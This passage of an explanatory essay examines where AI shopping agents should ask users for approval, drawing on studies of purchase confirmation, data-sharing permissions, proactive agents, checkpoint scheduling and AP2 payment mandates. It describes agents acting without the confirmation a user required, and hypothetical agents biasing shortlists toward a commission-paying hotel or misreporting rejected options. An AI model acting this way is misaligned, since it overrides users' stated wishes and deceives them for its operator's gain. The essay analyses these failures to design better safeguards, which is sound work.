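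An explicit budget was much more effective. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models made the purchase in only 0.4% of cases. When the price was below the limit and the instructions were more permissive, they bought more than 90% of the time, whether the price was low or close to the limit. The bicycle buyer's £900 limit would work similarly.

Shimizu and colleagues then added a controller, a second check that runs when the agent tries to put something in the cart or buy it. A cheaper model checks whether the product information shows that the product meets the shopper's main concern. If it doesn't, the controller replaces the purchase with a request for confirmation. The controller can't replace a request for confirmation with a purchase, so its mistakes give the agent no authority it lacked before.

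The researchers applied the controller to decisions that the models had already made. It stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, for all sixteen models and under every instruction. Even with the most permissive instruction, it asked for confirmation only 181 times, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. It rarely asked when the evidence was good. Using the shopping model's own assessment of the evidence, instead of a separate model's, would have caught only 60% of the weak purchases.

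These results partly reflect the test's design. The researchers wrote the product information to be clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient, and the controller checked for that difference. A real hotel page might be less clear, with the phrase "peaceful location" and a photograph of a busy road. The controller also doesn't account for price, refund terms or whether the shopper likes the product. It is a promising way to limit one kind of mistake, but nobody has yet shown that it works on live shopping sites.

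### Learning when one person wants a question

Even a perfect check on the evidence wouldn't suit everyone, because people want to be consulted about different things. The fifteen people in the shopping study often disagreed about the same case. When Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a person's own answers, it predicted that person's other answers better than a model trained on everyone else's. For hotels, the personal model correctly predicted whether the person would allow an automatic purchase 81% of the time, compared with 58% for the best single combination of AI model and instruction. For clothes, the figures were 86% and 71%. But people allowed automatic purchases in only about a quarter of the clothes cases, so a system that always withheld permission would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

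A few dozen answers were often enough to make useful predictions, but answers about one kind of purchase didn't help much in predicting decisions about another. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothes was poor at predicting hotel decisions, and vice versa, so an agent that has learned when to buy someone's clothes would have to start again with hotels.

The researchers also turned each person's pattern into a short written policy, for example to confirm first if the purchase is non-returnable, and gave it to the shopping models. Without the policy, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person would not have allowed it. The policy lowered that range to 11% to 48%, a large improvement but well short of the near-perfect results in Pochampally's rule tests. This is probably partly because a few general conditions can't settle every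 case, so the models still had to use judgement. With the policy, the models also failed to automatically make 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15% without it.

An agent often has to share a user's data before payment, and other researchers have tried to predict when people will allow this. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants saw requests for items such as a passport number or travel dates, and chose whether to share them always, just this once, not this time or never. The researchers then built a system that predicted these choices from a person's earlier decisions and those of people with similar habits.

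The system was right 85.1% of the time. With no earlier decisions to learn from, its accuracy was only 66.9%, slightly below the 69% it would have reached by always sharing. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. When the system made predictions only where it was most confident, accuracy reached 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests for the user to decide.

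An accuracy of 85% is less reassuring when some of the errors release personal data. The system granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused, which is about 47 unwanted releases in every 1,000 requests at the study's mix. The test also left out "just this once" and "not this time" answers, so it covered only cases in which people had a settled view. Knowing when to ask matters most for people who want to decide case by case.

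Past decisions can also be a poor guide to what people would want if they understood the request. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from such choices will repeat the mistake, and the user may never see another request that would let them correct it.

Letting people write the rules themselves doesn't necessarily solve this. Yan compared people who wrote rules in advance with people who approved every action and with an automated reviewer. The assistant took a larger share of the actions that nobody had asked for when it followed rules written in advance, about 20 percentage points more than under individual approval and about 14.5 more than under automated review. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and they then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested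 actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

### When the agent guesses wrong

People seem to mind when an agent acts without asking, even if it does the job well. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) examines agents that offer help before anyone requests it. For the study, 30 students and professionals read descriptions of such agents at work. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The session is correct and doesn't conflict with anything.

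When an agent stopped respecting such preferences, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it respected them again, trust rose by only 1.27 points. In one week-long sequence, trust began at 4.43 and recovered to only 3.43 after a single lapse, although participants considered the agent's final behaviour appropriate. When the work was equally good, they preferred the agent that respected the user's wishes about asking in 88.3% of comparisons.

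People don't always want the agent to wait, though. They accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing in only 26.7% of responses, but accepted work done overnight in 97.8%, even if it needed correction in the morning. Many people may therefore be happy for an agent to search and compare hotels while they sleep, as long as it waits until they wake up to book one. But they were reacting to written stories, and someone who actually finds a good hotel already booked might be more forgiving.

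Current agents often misjudge how far a user wants them to go. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in simulated situations lasting several days. Users differed in whether they wanted the agent to prepare something quietly, suggest it or carry it out. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's wishes 52.4% of the time, and the others did so between 39% and 51% of the time. AI judges mostly overlooked these lapses and gave high trust ratings to agents that did the work well. An operator that relies on such judges to test its agent could miss behaviour that loses users' trust.

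### Fixed rules or the agent's judgement

For actions that software can recognise, such as paying, cancelling a policy or sending a passport number, the evidence favours fixed rules. Models follow clear rules much more reliably than they judge unclear cases, and a rule is safer still if the payment system enforces it, because the agent then can't skip it. The agent's judgement is more useful for adding questions than for removing them. An agent that must always confirm a payment could also stop earlier to ask when a listing gives no evidence that the place is quiet, much as Shimizu and colleagues' controller does. If it fails to stop, the user misses the earlier warning but is still asked to confirm the payment.

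Fixed rules can't make people read the questions, however, and asking about everything would probably make them less careful. An agent could reasonably skip a question when it has good evidence of what the user wants and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Sharing someone's taste in films is one example, since people mostly agree on whether to share it. The case for skipping questions is much weaker for payments and identity documents.

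Fixed rules are a poor fit for the choices that produce a shortlist, as are the rules that Grok Bot's users can write. An agent's judgement matters most in these choices, but these experiments hardly test it there. Shimizu and colleagues chose the product before the agent saw the case. Pochampally's judging test supplied the proposed action, and the task version measured whether models asked and which tools they used, not which options they had discarded. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied a step before payment, but only the release of data. On Oh and colleagues' scale, gathering material without showing it to the user is the mildest form of intervention, so an agent that rules out 115 hotels without telling the user would count as barely intervening.

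The closest test is a group of twelve scenarios in Pochampally's benchmark that lack a necessary fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user wants to move. The ten models asked for it in all 600 answers. But unlike an unclear word such as "quiet", a missing fact of this kind stops the task.

A matched pair of requests could test this too. In one version of the York request, every sensible meaning of "quiet" would lead to the same four hotels. In the other, "quiet" could mean on a side street or in a village outside the city, and each meaning would produce a different shortlist. An agent that could tell when to ask would ask the user which they meant only in the second version, before discarding any hotels.

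## Where should approval points be placed?

If an agent searching for a quiet hotel asks what "quiet" means before it rules any out, the user's answer can still change the outcome. Operators can't rely on agents to recognize when to ask, so they have to choose some of these points in advance. One approach is to place checks where catching a mistake saves the most work.

### Checks timed to catch errors

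Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Most followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find where it first went wrong. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were unsure when to look, even when they could interrupt the agent at any time.

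The researchers turned this cycle into a scheduling problem. Each step of a task has some probability of going right, and after the first error every later step also counts as wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to a correct result is:

T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ p(m) × [D(m) + F + A(m) + R(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, in which case the only time left to count is R(j), the least expected time needed after step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could have occurred, each with probability p(m). For an error at step m, the user spends D(m) finding it and F explaining the correction, the agent spends A(m) redoing steps m to j, and supervision resumes from the last correct step, m − 1. The formula leaves out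 the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

A computer finds the best schedule of checks by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated photo-editing task with 16 steps, it had a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of going right. At 99%, only the final check remained. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

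They then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped for groceries or supplies, edited photographs and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with intermediate checks where the model placed them. The agent made an error at the same point both times. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with the intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with only a final check. Thirty-nine people preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

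Nearly all of the time saved by intermediate checks came from errors early in a task. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A wrong date at the start of a hotel search spoils everything after it, whereas a misspelt name on the booking form takes a moment to fix.

The 13.54% probably overstates what users would gain, because every task in that comparison contained an error. At the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues assumed (87.5% to 93% per step), about a third of the tasks would contain no errors, and extra checks on those tasks would only take up time. Users also spent about 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent. The wait matters to someone watching the screen, but a user who is cooking dinner meanwhile may not care whether the agent takes four minutes or five.

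### A simpler model with 12 steps

The trade-off is easier to see in a simpler model than Zhou and colleagues'. Suppose a task has 12 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each. Each check always reveals any error made since the last check, and the agent then redoes all the steps in between. A stretch of n steps succeeds with probability 0.95^n, so it takes 1/0.95^n attempts on average. If the only check comes after step 12, each attempt has a 54% chance of success, and the agent needs about 1.9 attempts on average.

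| When the user checks | Average steps | Average checks | Total cost if a check costs as much as one step | Total cost if a check costs as much as five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 22.2 | 1.9 | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| Every six steps | 16.3 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 29.9 |
| Every four steps | 14.7 | 3.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| Every step | 12.6 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 75.8 |

Checking every four steps saves about 7.5 steps and adds about 1.8 checks compared with one check at the end, so it is worthwhile if a check is less of a burden than about four steps. With a 1% error rate, the same schedule would save only about one step and add two checks, so a check would have to be less of a burden than about half a step. As agents become more reliable, saving steps becomes a weaker reason to interrupt the user.

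Both models also assume that the user recognises every error, which the experiments on checking contradict. Ordinary software can catch some errors without a person. For example, if the user has typed the dates, it can compare them with the booking form every time.

Neither model deals with divided loyalty. An agent can carry out every step correctly and still propose hotel C in Ghent because of the commission. The proposal would pass a check after each step, since the city, dates and price are all correct. A more reliable agent or more checks of this kind wouldn't help. To protect the user from a biased search, an approval has to cover the choices that led to the proposal.

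### Agreeing on criteria and sources

The earliest approval point is between the request and the search. The agent explains how it understands the request and where it intends to look, and the user can correct it before it discards any options. In the York example, the agent might say that it takes "quiet" to mean on a side street within the city, assumes the £180 includes breakfast, and will read every listing under that price on two booking sites.

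Some research systems already show the user a plan before starting work. Magentic-UI, a prototype Microsoft released in 2025, lets the user edit the plan and later asks for approval before certain actions. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of review because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals.

Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, recommends a similar screen, which he calls an intent preview. It lists the planned actions in plain language and lets the user accept the plan, edit it or take over. In his example, an airline has cancelled a flight, and the agent proposes to book a seat at 2:30 PM, tell the hotel about the late arrival and email the new itinerary. The traveller learns that this is the next available non-stop flight but doesn't see any other flights. An agent can therefore show its plan before it takes any action but after it has made the main choice.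 To be useful in York, the preview would have to appear before the agent had chosen a particular hotel.

The evidence for this approval point is indirect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the researchers planted the early errors, which were mistakes in execution rather than misunderstandings of what the user wanted. Yocco offers design advice but no experiment. He suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, but a high acceptance rate could also mean that users aren't reading the plans. His more informative measure is the share of test participants who can list a plan's steps ten seconds after it disappears.

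Approving the criteria has two weaknesses. Many hotels on quiet streets cost less than £180, so an agent can follow the criteria and still favour hotels that pay a commission. People also often learn what they want by seeing options. A couple who approve "a side street" may later prefer a river view, but by then the agent has discarded every hotel on the river. It makes sense to fix requirements people know in advance, such as dates, a price ceiling or step-free access, and to treat the rest as a first guess.

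### A shortlist that shows the rejected hotels

The agent could stop again when it has a shortlist, and show what it left out and why. In the original York search, it could have reported briefly that it had proposed four hotels, rejected 21 and never opened 115. From those numbers alone, the user could have seen that the search was narrow. The agent could also name a few near misses, such as a hotel at £184 or one on a busy road with quiet rooms at the back, and let the user put them back on the list.

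This approval could have a large effect, since the user in Ghent would pick hotel A if the agent listed it and described it accurately. It could also help users discover their preferences. If the agent took "quiet" to mean on a side street, it could include one village hotel for contrast. Many people would find it easier to choose between the two than to define "quiet" beforehand.

No experiment has yet shown how well people use a list of rejected options. The obvious weakness is that the agent that rejects the options also writes the list. An operator that wants to sell C can have its agent list A as rejected for having few reviews, or leave A out, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. The operators with the strongest reason to hide A are also the least likely to volunteer an honest list.

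Ordinary software could reduce the agent's control by adding some hotels under fixed rules. For example, it could always show the cheapest and the best-reviewed hotel that meet the user's firm requirements, plus one chosen at random. The random hotel would often be a poor choice for that user, but over thousands of bookings, these random picks would show whether the agent regularly leaves out hotels that users prefer when they see them. The software could add only hotels listed on the sites the agent had searched.

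### Before data or an offer goes out

An agent should ask for approval before it does something the user can't later undo, such as sending a passport number or making a binding offer. The approval screen would name the recipient, the data and the reason for sending it. Most hotel searches need only the dates and the number of guests, so the agent can usually withhold names and phone numbers until the user has chosen a hotel. The user can then approve the booking choice and the release of data in one step.

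Negotiation needs a broader approval, because asking the user before every counter-offer would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. The buyer of the electric bicycle could approve an opening offer, a maximum price and the facts the agent may mention, and could also require the agent to make every offer subject to the buyer's final approval. The agent could then haggle alone within those terms, with clear instructions not to reveal the £900 limit.

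People may approve requests to share data too readily. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, participants usually agreed to share data that they wrongly believed the assistant needed. The approval screen should therefore show which fields the hotel requires, and software can read these from the booking form. Even a well-informed approval at this stage does not improve the shortlist.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose rules for what a user's authorisation should contain. Most of the paper is an economic model of who should decide whether an agent may use someone's account on a website: the website, the user or a certification system. They favour certification, under which a website could no longer reject a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still refuse an unsafe one. In their main simulation, certification lowers the economic loss from 19.5% under website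 control to 9.5%. Those figures follow from assumed values and don't estimate any real market.

Under the proposed rules, an authorisation would state which agent may act, what data it may see, for how long, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. Permission for one task would not extend to the next, so an agent allowed to organise travel options could not also buy or cancel them. The user would have to separately confirm irreversible transfers, legally binding submissions and messages that materially affect other people. The user could withdraw permission at any time, which would stop any pending work.

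In York, these rules would make the agent stop before payment and probably before it submitted the form. But Zhang and Xu class product comparison as a low-risk task that needs only light checks, which is reasonable for websites and third parties because a comparison can hardly harm them. The user in Ghent, however, loses 50 euros during the comparison. Certification could help this user in another way, because the agent would have more products to compare if sellers such as Amazon could no longer turn away a qualified agent.

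### What a signed mandate proves

A user who wants the agent to buy something overnight can't approve the finished proposal, but can sign a mandate beforehand. Google announced a system for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released a version that supports purchases while the user is away.

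Suppose the York user wants the agent to book a room as soon as one becomes free. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent first states its interpretation of the request. It then drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and from whom, and one for payment. A separate screen shows them to the user, who confirms, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary software, not a language model, must run this screen, because a model could misreport what the user is signing.

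When the agent finds a room, the hotel signs the final booking details. The agent then creates "closed" mandates for that booking and signs them with its own key. Software at the hotel and the payment companies checks whether the booking meets the conditions in the open mandates, and rejects it if not. If the hotel can't tell whether the booking meets the conditions, it can require the user to come back and confirm it. The process is simpler when the user is present from the start, because they approve the finished booking directly.

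The conditions can specify sellers, acceptable items and quantities, a price range, a total budget, how often the agent may buy, and which card it may use. Companies can add new kinds of conditions if they also supply a procedure for software to test them. "Free cancellation" would probably qualify, but "quiet" would first need a measurable definition, such as a minimum score for noise in guest reviews.

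A mandate is therefore good evidence of what the user authorised and whether the purchase stayed within those terms. If the agent books a room at £200 a night under a mandate with a £180 limit, the companies' software should reject the payment. If it doesn't, the user has a signed record to use in a dispute. A chat with the agent would be much weaker evidence.

The mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns product discovery to the shopping agent but doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. Every available hotel in York under £180 would satisfy a mandate that specified only the dates and the price. In Ghent, the agent could draft a mandate for hotel C, the user could sign it, and every check would succeed even if hotel C was a poor choice.

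The operator can also produce much of the record. One company may provide both the agent and the screen on which the user consents. In one version of the system, the operator's key signs the mandate instead of the user's. The signature then shows that the operator vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is with the operator.

Mandates can support a better kind of approval, though, in which the user compares the options and the agent can still act quickly. Because a mandate can list several acceptable items, the user could review a shortlist in the evening and sign a mandate covering three hotels. The agent could then book whichever had a room at the agreed price while the user slept.

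A price limit in a mandate can also reveal to the seller what a buyer can pay. AP2 keeps the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and has agents reveal to each recipient only the conditions it needs to check. A seller that processes its own payments might still see the limit, but only after it had signed a price, and it could remember the limit for the next sale.

Other organisations are working on similar systems. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related technology it developed with Google. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer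 Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) says that any one protocol is unlikely to win, so merchants will probably have to support several.

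The payment standards mainly address who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone can confirm it, a question that Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, raises in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Yokota (2026), in *When AI Helps You Shop, How Do You Confirm an Order*, separates three events that are easy to confuse: a product appears on the screen, a person decides to buy it, and the seller receives an order. Mandates connect the decision to the order, but they can't show why that product appeared instead of another.

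### Fewer questions and other safeguards

Each of these approval points takes attention, and a user who faces all of them in every task will soon develop approval fatigue. Operators can reduce the number by combining questions, such as asking about the choice of hotel and the release of data together. They can also vary the number by task. Yocco suggests a setting for each kind of task, ranging from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. A user might let the agent reorder printer paper without asking but want to see a shortlist for every hotel.

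The timing of a question also affects how much it burdens the user. A user who has just typed a request is still thinking about it and can answer a question about "quiet" in seconds, but an hour later the same question would interrupt something else. A shortlist can usually wait until the user has time to read it, unless rooms are selling quickly.

Some safeguards, such as a cancellation period, need no approval because the agent acts first and the user can object later. Yocco recommends an undo button that shows how long it will work, for example 15 minutes. In York, the agent could book a room with free cancellation, and the couple could keep looking until the deadline. They wouldn't lose the last room and would have a decent fallback, but refundable rates often cost more, and cancelling wouldn't undo sharing the couple's phone number.

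A cancellation period helps only if the user finds out that something is wrong. The Ghent user with poor prospects would have no more reason to search after booking C than before, and would probably keep it. Yocco proposes that operators stop automating a task if users reverse more than 5% of the agent's actions. That would expose an agent that often books the wrong dates, but users don't reverse a booking because of a better hotel they have never heard of.

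A spending cap requires very little of the user's attention and limits the damage from an error. The models in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment almost always stayed within one, and a payment company can enforce it even if the agent doesn't. But a cap would allow both the bicycle at £880 and hotel C.

A second agent from a different operator can catch what the first one omitted. To look for a better option, it needs only the request, the dates and the first agent's proposal, not the user's name or email account. If each agent has a 50% chance of missing hotel A and the two chances are independent, both will miss it only 25% of the time. Often they won't be independent, because a hotel that blocks all agents is missing from both searches, and two operators that earn the same commission from hotel C have the same reason to propose it. The user may also have to pay for a second subscription,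 which makes more sense for a honeymoon than for a weekend trip.

Audits cover many bookings, so they can detect a bias that no single user could prove. They wouldn't get the Ghent user a better hotel that weekend, but the threat of a penalty could change what the operator does. If inspectors examine one booking in 100 and always recognise the bias, the penalty for each biased booking they catch has to exceed 2,800 euros. Otherwise, the extra 28 euros from each booking of C will still make the bias profitable on average. Compensation of 50 euros for each user they identify would therefore be too small to deter the operator.

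These safeguards complement approval more than they replace it. Caps and cancellation periods limit the harm from a mistake, so the agent can reasonably ask fewer questions about cheap or refundable purchases. But the agent can't learn from them whether the couple would prefer a river view.

### The York booking with three approval points

The York booking could have three approval points: one before the search, one at the shortlist and one at payment. The agent would do everything else without asking, including opening pages, comparing reviews and sorting results.

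Before searching, the agent would show how it understood the request on a screen that takes a few seconds to read. It would give the dates, say whether the £180 included breakfast, and let the user choose either meaning of "quiet" or see some results for each. It would also name the sites it planned to search and the range of commissions they paid its operator. The user could add a site or exclude paid listings.

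At the shortlist, the user would see perhaps five hotels, including one from the village and two that ordinary software had picked for price and reviews. Each entry would show the hotel's full price, cancellation terms and commission. Below the list, the agent would report how many listings it had rejected for each reason, how many it had not opened and which pages had failed to load. Choosing a hotel would also allow the agent to send that hotel, and no other, the details its form required.

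At payment, the screen would repeat the hotel, dates, total and cancellation terms, with the terms copied directly from the hotel's page. The payment system would enforce this approval point so the agent couldn't skip it by mistake.

| Approval point | Error | Misread preference | Divided loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Wrong dates or number of guests | A wrong meaning of "quiet" or of the budget | Partly, if the user adds a site or excludes paid listings |
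| At the shortlist | A page that failed to load, or a hotel rejected for a false reason | Wishes that the user discovers by comparing hotels | A better hotel that the agent ranked low, if it appears on the screen |
| At payment | A changed price, a wrong date or different cancellation terms | Little, with only one hotel on the screen | Almost nothing |

Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, and people would certainly miss some problems at every stage. But unlike a single final confirmation, it gives the user a chance to notice a misread preference or a biased list while alternatives are still on the screen. A few minutes of attention seems proportionate for a stay costing up to £360, but for a £12 purchase, a spending cap and a right to return the item would usually be enough.

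If the room is refundable, two approval points could be enough. When the user picks a hotel from the shortlist, they could sign a mandate for that hotel, those dates and that total. The agent could then pay without asking again unless the price or terms had changed. These checks would still miss any hotel that wasn't on the sites searched, so a couple who care enough could have a second agent look for something better before the free cancellation period ends.
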